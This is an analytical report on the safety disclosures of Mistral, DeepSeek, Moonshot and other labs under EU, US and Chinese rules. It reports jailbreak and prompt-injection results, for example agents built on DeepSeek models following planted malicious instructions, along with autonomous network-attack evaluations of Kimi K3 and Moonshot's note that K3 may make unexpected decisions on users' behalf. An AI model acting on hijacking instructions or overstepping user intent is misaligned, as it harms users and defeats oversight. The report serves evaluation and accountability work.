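The simplest explanation is that Mistral had no systemic-risk model until at least October 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page on the company's legal site, classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. Outsiders cannot check the classification because Mistral has not disclosed the number of training tokens. If the classification is right, the safety chapter required no framework, Model Report or public summary for Large 3, and Mistral's signature had little effect on its safety documents.

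This explanation is less certain for Large 4, whose classification is unknown. With 49 billion active parameters, the model would cross the European threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same number of active parameters and used 33 trillion tokens. Mistral's hardware also makes it plausible that Large 4 crossed the threshold. If each of the company's 3,800 chips averaged 10^15 operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak speed, together they would perform 10^25 operations in about a month.

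Mistral could still try to persuade the Commission that Large 4 falls short of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter would have some sympathy, because they wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Mistral's coding results also help its case, since human judges preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of prompts.

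Its claims about cybersecurity suggest the opposite. Mistral advertised the preview as one of the top five models on an independent cybersecurity index, with the highest score of any model on one of the tests. But that top score is weaker evidence than it looks. By Mistral's own account, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the test because they refused to do it.

A second possibility is that Mistral has written the documents and sent them only to the AI Office. It has clearly done some testing, and the Code would let it keep its framework and Model Report confidential. But there is no public evidence that Mistral has filed either. If it has, it may still not have been entitled to withhold a public summary, and its case for doing so for Large 4 would be weak.

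The remaining possibility is that Mistral owes documents it has not written. It published the training-data summary for Ministral 3 months late, so its signature on the Code does not guarantee that it meets its duties on time. But the late summary does not show that Mistral broke the Code's safety chapter, because it concerned training data, and OpenAI was also late with a summary despite publishing detailed system cards.

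Mistral could help distinguish between these explanations by publishing Large 4's classification or its number of training tokens. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and an entry for Large 4 would rule out the first explanation. Outsiders would need a statement from Mistral or the AI Office, or an enforcement decision, to tell a confidential filing from a missing one. On current evidence, the first explanation is the most likely for the models up to Small 4, but the question is open for Large 4.

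None of this excuses the absence of the safety framework that Mistral promised at the Seoul summit in 2024, because that promise was not limited to models above the European threshold. The Future of Life Institute's July index found no framework, and none has come to light since. A document on an obscure page could have been missed, as some of Mistral's training summaries were for a time, but Mistral would do little to fulfill its promise by publishing a framework that readers cannot find.

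### Mistral's position on risk and regulation

Mistral has long argued for lighter rules on models. During the 2023 negotiations over the AI Act, it wanted the law to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying models. In July 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the Commission to delay parts of the Act by two years. Mistral announced the same month that it would sign the Code, which is compatible with wanting lighter rules because a company can oppose a rule and still choose the easiest way to comply with it.

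Mensch has also dismissed some fears about advanced AI, and said in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk, and at times dismisses it, without offering a strategy for controlling advanced systems. They urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. Mistral did not return the Institute's survey, in which it could have described any unpublished work.

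In its announcement of Large 4, Mistral made the more practical argument that organisations should be able to run a capable model themselves, under their own policies. Security staff often have to reproduce an attack to prove that a flaw is real, and closed models may refuse to help. A company is also in danger if it loses access to a model during an attack. Mistral considers the case stronger because attackers already get around closed models' safeguards.

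Defenders do have this problem, as the closed models' near-zero scores illustrate. But attackers can download the same weights, and Mistral has not published an estimate of how much attackers gain compared with defenders. Its argument supports releasing the weights but does not support withholding the risk assessment. IBM, for example, has published risk-test results alongside its open weights.

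## DeepSeek from R1 to V4

Like Mistral, DeepSeek lets anyone download its main models and publishes little about their risks. But the company, based in Hangzhou, China, describes how it builds its models in much more detail than Mistral does. Its fullest safety evaluation covers R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, and appeared in a scientific journal eight months after the model's release. The model card for DeepSeek-V4, from April 2026, includes no risk tests.

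The V4 card closely matches a form in the EU's Code of Practice, so European law probably shaped it. But the parts DeepSeek used cover technical facts, and no law that clearly applied to V4 required DeepSeek to publish risk-test results.

### What came with R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a technical report in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the report explained how to train one.

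DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained. It first used reinforcement learning alone to make an experimental model, R1-Zero, which reasoned well but produced outputs that mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. Some were R1-Zero outputs that people had tidied up, according to passages of the report that Stanford CRFM reproduces. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning and more fine-tuning, and a final round of training rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

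The only measured effect of this safety training mentioned in the report is that R1 scored lower than V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, mainly because it refused some of the questions. DeepSeek did not report how often R1 refused dangerous requests, or whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, noted that users could easily jailbreak an earlier, weaker DeepSeek model, meaning trick it into ignoring its restrictions. The model had reportedly given one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

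### The safety evaluation in *Nature*

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 with a long supplement. *Nature*'s reporters wrote that DeepSeek had added details about training data and safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

The supplement includes a safety report. DeepSeek ran R1 on public safety benchmarks alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, tested it in 50 languages and tried to jailbreak it. DeepSeek concluded that R1 on its own had a moderate level of safety, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 did better with the "risk control system" in DeepSeek's own service. This system checks conversations against a list of keywords, then uses DeepSeek-V3 to review the flagged ones and determine whether to withdraw the answer.

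People who download R1 get the model without that system, so the "moderate" result applies to them. DeepSeek also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that others could remove its protections by training it further. These admissions are useful and fairly candid, but R1 had already been available to download since January.

The tests also left a large gap, because they measured whether R1 would produce harmful content but not how much it could help someone trying to build a weapon. Meta had attempted to measure this in its uplift studies for Llama 3. A model can fail many refusal tests and still know too little to be dangerous, or pass most of them and be very dangerous once someone removes its restrictions.

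The supplement also gave more detail about training data. DeepSeek wrote that it had pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added AI-generated text. Some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. This disclosure partly addressed suspicion that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's work. Stanford CRFM still gave DeepSeek no point for explaining how it acquired its data, because the supplement did not distinguish between pages DeepSeek had crawled and existing datasets. DeepSeek had not named its web crawler either, and someone who asked for the name on the code-sharing site GitHub had received no reply.

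This evaluation most likely exists because a journal's reviewers asked for it. Neither law explains it, since R1 came out before the EU duties began and SB 53 was still a bill when the paper appeared.

### The disclosure page

DeepSeek also has a page about all its models, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. Its three parts cover how the models work, the data used to train them, and their limitations and risks.

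DeepSeek's discussion of limitations focuses on hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. The company cannot guarantee that its models will avoid this, and it tells users not to treat answers as professional advice. Its service displays warnings on the welcome page, after each generated text and at the bottom of the screen.

The passage on misuse lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. DeepSeek calls the technology neutral and says the risk comes from how people use it. The company says it has an internal risk management system, assesses its models' safety and has testers attack them, but it gives no results and does not link any of this work to a particular model.

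The page is a weaker disclosure than the *Nature* supplement, although it covers more models. Readers can learn from it that DeepSeek does some safety testing, but not whether the testing was good or what DeepSeek would do if a model failed.

### The V4 model card

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The model card gives 27 April as its publication date but 24 April as the date of its last update. It is eight pages long, including the cover. The table lists all its headings.

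| Heading | What DeepSeek disclosed |
|---|---|
| General Information | The provider, the two models' names and the release date; "N/A" for dependence on other models |
| Model properties | Architecture, text as the only modality, three reasoning modes, a context length of 1 million tokens, total and active parameters |
| Methods of distribution and licenses | Public download sites and an API; the MIT licence |
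| Use | Terms of use, intended uses, and where to find instructions and hardware requirements |
| Model data | Broad types of training data and the treatment of personal information |

DeepSeek (2026) describes V4 as suitable for everyday use, such as answering questions and performing general tasks as an agent. It does not list any uses to avoid, but refers API customers to its terms of service. The word "risk" appears once, in a sentence about avoiding the collection of personal information.

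The V4 card doesn't include tests for dangerous capabilities, refusal rates, resistance to hijacking, signs of deception, the safeguards on the finished model, the reasons for releasing it or whether outsiders had tested it. A full system card would cover all of these. The V4 card's length doesn't justify the omissions, because xAI reported results for nine or more kinds of risk in a card of the same length for Grok 4.20.

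The card also omits benchmark scores, which DeepSeek put in a separate card on the download site Hugging Face and in its technical report. The Hugging Face card recommends V4's fastest mode for routine tasks and "low-risk decisions", but this is advice on choosing a mode, not an assessment of the model's dangers.

The V4 card lists public information from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies as the sources of pre-training data. For later training, DeepSeek used question-and-answer pairs that its researchers wrote or generated automatically. A small portion of these may have been based on what users had typed. DeepSeek says it anonymises this material so that nobody can link it to a person.

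Most of that section repeats the general disclosure page word for word, but DeepSeek left two of the page's passages about safety out of the V4 card. In one, it describes filtering hate speech, pornography and violence from its training data and checking the data for bias. In the other, it mentions making special safety data to align its models with human values. The V4 card therefore contains less information about safety than the general page.

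### Signs of the EU's form

The V4 card's structure suggests a link to European law, though the card names no specific law and refers only in general terms to laws on intellectual property, trade secrets and privacy. The Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form for the technical documents that Article 53 requires, and the form's first four headings are the same as those in DeepSeek's card. Several row labels also match, including "Model dependencies", "Acceptable Use Policy" and "Technical means for model integration". DeepSeek also calls V4 a "general-purpose AI model", which is the Act's term.

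DeepSeek left out the form's sections on the training process, the computation used and the energy consumed, which are mainly for the AI Office and national authorities. The sections in its card contain roughly what a downstream company is entitled to know, so the card looks like the document for those companies, published openly.

DeepSeek may not have been required to produce this document, since V4 could qualify for the open-source exemption. DeepSeek was also not on the list of the Code's signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025. But V4-Pro is so close to the threshold for systemic risk that DeepSeek had reason to be careful, and the exemption itself requires developers to publish information about a model's architecture and use, which is easy to do by filling in an existing form.

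DeepSeek collects these documents on a web page titled *Transparency*. The April 2026 version lists only V4 and V3.2, the latter released on 1 December 2025. Both came out after the EU duties began, and the page omits the earlier R1 and original V3. That fits a page made to meet those duties, but the page also omits V3.1, which came out in late August 2025, after they began. DeepSeek may have listed only the models it was promoting at the time.

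The law clearly requires an EU training summary for V4, which is separate from the model card. The AI Accountability Lab found the summary only after enforcement had begun, and gave it a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. The model card could not have replaced it, because the card lacks details that the official template includes, such as collection dates and the names of crawlers. The card also contains no information on risk, and the summary could not fill that gap because the template does not cover risk.

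### What China requires

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all have duties in China that could have produced public safety documents, but most of the information goes to the government.

A company that launches an AI tool with significant influence on the Chinese public must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* describes the register as a public record that includes tools from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. An entry identifies the tool and its provider and describes the tool's purpose, but does not include the company's assessment of the tool's security.

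Since August 2023, chatbots and similar services for the Chinese public have also needed a security assessment. The technical standard behind it requires a company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The company must also check its training data by hand and exclude sources with too much illegal content.

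In some respects, this test for chatbots offered to the public is stricter than anything in SB 53, which sets no pass marks. But its 31 risks are mostly about unlawful or politically unacceptable content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of people's rights. China's AI safety guidance does discuss AI systems that help with weapons of mass destruction or escape control, but it is not binding.

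These rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so the assessment can include filters that a company adds around its model. Someone abroad who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters, which is not the product the regulator assessed. DeepSeek found in its own tests that R1 was safer with the filters than without them.

The table compares what the companies do with what outsiders can read.

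| Requirement or programme | What the company does | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | Describes the tool and assesses its security | A short entry in the register |
| Security assessment | Tests its data, answers and refusals | Usually only that the service has been registered |
| State-linked evaluations | Submits a model for testing | Certificates and mostly anonymous results |
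| AI Safety Commitments | Promises to test models and be transparent | The promises |

The evaluations come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In July 2025, it published safety results for 15 coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT classed two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Most of CAICT's results do not name the model.

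Because the results don't name the models, a company choosing between Qwen and GLM can learn that most of the 15 models had a medium risk or worse, but not which ones to avoid. In another test, CAICT found that attacks tripled the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, and again did not name it. But anonymity may make companies more willing to submit a model, since a poor result will not embarrass them.

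CAICT has named DeepSeek at least once. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. ChinAI also reports that researchers at Peking University found that a short question about paths in a tree could trap R1 in endless reasoning. These findings are public because outsiders reported them, and DeepSeek's V4 card has no section where comparable results would fit.

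CAICT invited companies to enter their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Taking part is voluntary. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies Chinese AI rules, said that China does not require developers of frontier models to run regular adversarial tests. It relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

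### The promises of 17 companies

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments announced by CAICT. They promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about capabilities and limitations, and set up internal safety teams or procedures. Singer found that some of the language was identical to that of the Seoul commitments and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones.

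The Chinese text is stronger than the Seoul commitments on protecting data and infrastructure, and has a specific line on safety measures for open-source models. It is weaker on "red lines" that a company must not cross, which are central to the Seoul commitments and matter most for a published framework. Singer suggests that the government wanted to encourage AI as a source of economic growth and may have considered red lines too restrictive.

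DeepSeek never promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit, a promise that Mistral and Z.ai made and broke. It did promise to be transparent about its models' limitations. It partly keeps that promise in the hallucination section of its disclosure page, but does very little to keep it in the V4 model card.

The commitments carry more weight than a purely private promise because CAICT belongs to the state and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. Singer points out that earlier pledges from this alliance foreshadowed Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But so far, no comparable rule has required Chinese developers to publish risk tests for frontier models.

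The regulator can act forcefully without publishing documents. In September 2026, it summoned seven AI companies and began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data, according to a report by The Information cited in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had alleged that the seven companies secretly sent their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers to improve their own models. It attributed more than 12.1 million of these exchanges, within 14 days in July, to DeepSeek. DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented publicly.

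DeepSeek tells users on its disclosure page that it may train on what they type, but does not mention passing requests to another company's model. If Anthropic is right, the omission is important. The Chinese investigation might establish the facts, but the regulator can question staff and order a product withdrawn without going to court, so the evidence may never become public.

### Which rules explain the newer documents

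EU rules are the best explanation for the V4 card and training summary. The EU template accounts for the summary, and the card resembles the EU form too closely for coincidence. The evidence for the card is still circumstantial, because DeepSeek did not explain why it wrote the card. Enforcement had not begun in April 2026, so DeepSeek was either preparing for a duty or a future request, or trying to show European customers that V4 was legally safe to adopt.

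Chinese rules better explain the disclosure page. China's regulations on algorithms require companies to publish the basic principles and main mechanisms of their systems, and the title and first section of DeepSeek's page cover the same subjects. The Chinese version appeared on 1 September 2025, the day that new Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect. DeepSeek also writes of protecting users' "right to know and control", which is closer to the language of consumer rights than to that of the AI Act. European pressure may still have influenced the English version, which Chinese law would not have required.

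Data-protection cases probably influenced what both documents cover. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The next day, the authority banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, after finding that they could still use the website. Investigations followed in more than ten other European countries (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*).

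The data protection authorities complained, among other things, that DeepSeek had trained on personal data without a clear legal basis or a way to opt out. DeepSeek's later documents seem partly to respond to these complaints. The longest paragraph in the V4 card is about personal information, and DeepSeek tells users on its disclosure page that they can opt out of having their data used for training. Data protection authorities had no reason to request a biological weapons test, and DeepSeek did not provide one.

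Christakis and Raj call DeepSeek's approach "selective engagement". DeepSeek satisfied South Korea's privacy regulator and resumed service there within ten weeks, but it appointed the representative required by EU data protection law only in late May 2025. Italy's ban was still in force a year after it began. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to South Korea's record of tough enforcement and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted each market. If they are right, DeepSeek's 2026 documents show that it had begun to take European rules more seriously, or at least those it could meet by completing a form.

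In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a separate consumer protection case into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. In April 2026, DeepSeek made commitments to the authority on disclosing this risk. The French company Mistral also made commitments on the subject, so they were not limited to Chinese companies.

The investigation may have influenced the warnings that DeepSeek describes on its disclosure page, although the Chinese labelling rules explain some of them equally well. The investigation does little to explain the V4 card, which came out in the same month as the commitments and does not mention hallucination. Mistral's commitments also deal with what chatbot users see, and they don't give a company that downloads Mistral Large 4 any information about cyberattacks or weapons.

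DeepSeek could add a hallucination warning without measuring anything, whereas a useful test of biological weapons knowledge requires experts, a suitable benchmark and a decision about what score is too high. None of the four sources of pressure required DeepSeek to publish risk tests like this.

### The US government's evaluation of V4-Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published the most detailed official evaluation of V4-Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model's release. CAISI (2026) found V4-Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had put the gap at three to six months.

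CAISI ran the model on rented chips, with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check its set-up, it first reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test, GPQA-Diamond. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so their questions were less likely to be in a model's training data.

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
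|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them:

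probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, which makes its odds about 12 times as high:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

The eight-month estimate depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. Each field counted equally, and two fields, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each. V4-Pro did poorly on both, and they had a large effect on the total. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. In science and mathematics, V4-Pro was close to the American models or ahead of some of them. A user who mainly needs those skills may find the gap much smaller than eight months.

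CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good defence against the suspicion that an American agency picked tests to make a Chinese model look weak. It also found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks it compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### How far outside tests can replace a developer's card

CAISI's evaluation is better evidence of V4's capabilities than a developer's card would be, because CAISI is an outside tester with no product to sell. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI tested it on a wider selection and found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

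The evaluation includes much less on risk. The hacking challenges are the only test that directly measures a dangerous skill, and CAISI did not assign a risk level to the score. CAISI also did not test whether V4-Pro refuses harmful requests, resists hijacking, helps with biological or chemical weapons, or tends to deceive.

CAISI had tested some of these subjects in 2025, when it compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models. With a common jailbreak, the updated R1 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. NIST warned that the DeepSeek models' security weaknesses and censorship could put developers, consumers and national security at risk. These results are far more useful to a prospective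 customer than anything in DeepSeek's V4 card, but they are for older models and don't show whether V4 has the same weaknesses.

An outside agency chooses which risks to test based on its own priorities and budget, and its choices may change from one model to the next. A developer with a safety framework has to run the same core tests each time or explain why it did not. This consistency is one of the main advantages of a system card, even though the developer has an interest in the results.

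Outside testers also cannot report on DeepSeek's internal decisions, such as what test result, if any, would have made it delay V4-Pro. CAISI ran the model on its own machines, so it did not assess the filters in DeepSeek's app.

Outside tests quickly go out of date when a developer updates its model. CAISI's results are for the April version of V4-Pro, and DeepSeek released a new version on Hugging Face on 13 August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. More training can improve a model's hacking skills or weaken its refusals, and only DeepSeek can test a new version before everyone else can download it.

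## Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai

Moonshot, a Beijing startup whose Kimi models compete with DeepSeek's, published a risk test of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It reported how often the model could write a working cyberattack and how much of that ability Moonshot had removed before releasing the weights. Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 clearly required Moonshot to publish these results, and DeepSeek included no risk tests in its V4 model card.

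The EU Act very probably requires Moonshot to publish a training summary, but no summary from Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai was known by early December 2026. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba and Z.ai some credit for openness, though neither had published a safety framework.

### Whether the companies owed training summaries

Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 before the EU duties began on 2 August 2025. If those models were already on the EU market, their summaries are not due until August 2027. The same deadline may apply to some later K2 models that Moonshot released before K3.

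Kimi K3 came too late for that extension. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 in its chatbot, apps and API, then posted the weights for download. Moonshot therefore very probably owed a summary from the first day Europeans could use K3, unless it had clearly excluded the EU, and there is no sign that it had. An updated summary could also cover K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3.

| Model | Summary found by early December 2026 | When one was due |
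|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | No | August 2027, if on the EU market before August 2025 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | No | Very probably July 2026 |
| Qwen 3 | No | August 2027, if on the EU market before August 2025 |
| Qwen4-Max | No | At launch, if Alibaba offers it in the EU and it came from a new pre-training run |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | No | At launch, on the same two conditions |

A summary could exist on a page that searchers have missed, as happened for a time with Mistral's. Even if a company failed to publish a required summary, only the AI Office or a court can establish a breach, and no finding against these three companies is public. Any of the three could have received one of the AI Office's requests in August.

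### What Moonshot published with Kimi K2 and K3

Moonshot was fairly open about how it made Kimi K2. In its technical report, it gave the number of active parameters and training tokens and explained its main training methods. The report also had a short section of safety tests, in which Moonshot tried harmful requests and jailbreaks on K2 and competing open models. Like DeepSeek's tests of R1, these measured what the model would answer, not how much it could help a capable attacker.

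The launch post for the next generation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), is almost entirely about capabilities. Moonshot wrote that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 "experts" at a time. At launch, it did not disclose the number of active parameters, the training data, the training methods or the licence, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The share of experts in use suggests at least 50 billion active parameters. With that many, K3 would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk if it was trained on more than about 33 trillion tokens.

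The post has no risk-test results. Moonshot listed three limitations. Two are that K3's output can be unstable when other software drops its earlier reasoning, and that its user experience is worse than that of the best American models. The third, which is closer to a safety problem, is that K3 can be too proactive. When an instruction is ambiguous, it "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Moonshot advised developers to set firmer limits in the system prompt, but did not report how often K3 makes such decisions or how serious the consequences have been.

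Other details in the post are relevant to risk, although Moonshot did not present them that way. An early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Some developers test whether their models can automate AI research, because that could speed up progress beyond what they can control. Moonshot reported K3's kernel work as an achievement, as xAI did with Grok 4.6. Moonshot also mentioned in a footnote that 10% of the tasks in its own coding benchmark had triggered the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it described no safeguards for K3.

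Moonshot published a technical report when it released K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Customers had already been using K3 before this fuller account was available. It is unclear whether the report added any risk tests.

| Item | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
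| Main document | Technical report | Launch post, then a technical report | Launch post |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion | "3T-class", built on K3 |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | Not disclosed at launch | Not disclosed at launch |
| Training tokens | 15.5 trillion | Not disclosed at launch | Not disclosed at launch |
| Risk tests | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | None in the launch post | Writing working cyberattacks |
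| Weights | Available to download | Promised within 11 days of launch | Promised within 11 days of launch |

### The British and American evaluation of K3

Moonshot launched K3 before releasing its weights, so outsiders could test the model before anyone could download it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American agency CAISI published a joint report on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

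ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

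| Result | Kimi K3 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

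K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which in June had been the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities. The most worrying result is that K3 completed one network attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alerts and was deliberately built with a path for the attack.

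K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The scores may therefore understate how much help with an attack an ordinary user could get from K3 compared with its American competitors.

The results were preliminary. The evaluators could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, interpreted the evaluation as placing K3 about six months behind the American frontier. UK AISI had earlier estimated the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI warned that even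 with this gap, open models create a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse.

NIST had earlier evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Moonshot's K2, on hacking, software, science and mathematics, and scored how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The K3 evaluation was more useful to people worried about misuse because it also examined whether the safeguards worked.

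### The hacking data Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Beijing time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, which placed it between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The extra training also made the model better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Moonshot responded. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data used for mid-training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and the final training. Maier infers that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems right for the general data, but training a model on security tasks is closer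 to deliberate.

Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks. To measure the effect, it tested the finished model and a version trained with the security material on an internal benchmark built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's normal protections on. K3's score comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

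| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But its score was still 48 points higher than K3's. Without the removal it would have been 57.5 points higher, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot released a model that was much better at this kind of attack than the one the two governments had tested three months earlier.

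Moonshot's test is probably easier than ExploitBench, at least for Kimi models. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws. The hint may be one reason for the difference. K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's test therefore does not show that it matches the best models on ExploitBench.

The comparison with the unfiltered version is still valuable, and other developers rarely publish one. Mistral reported how often Large 4 refuses malicious requests, but not how its training choices changed the model's abilities. Other developers can learn from Moonshot's figures that removing obvious security data has a measurable but small effect, and that a model trained on enough general coding keeps much of the ability.

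TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face in early November. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison. They can also train the released model on security data, which could restore some of what Moonshot took out.

The disclosure covers little beyond hacking. Maier mentions a hallucination test, on which the error rate fell from 23.4% to 8.3%, but no results on biological weapons, deception or loss of control. He also found nothing in the launch post about K3.1 Pro's training data or compute.

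### Moonshot's release principle

Moonshot said it made the change because it does not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It said K3.1 Pro still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders check their own software, including old systems that few people review, and that powerful abilities should spread gradually.

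This is a clearer release rule than anything Mistral or DeepSeek has published, and it gives Moonshot a reason to measure hacking ability before each release. But the limit rises when American companies release stronger models, so Moonshot can release stronger weights a few months later even if defenders have not caught up.

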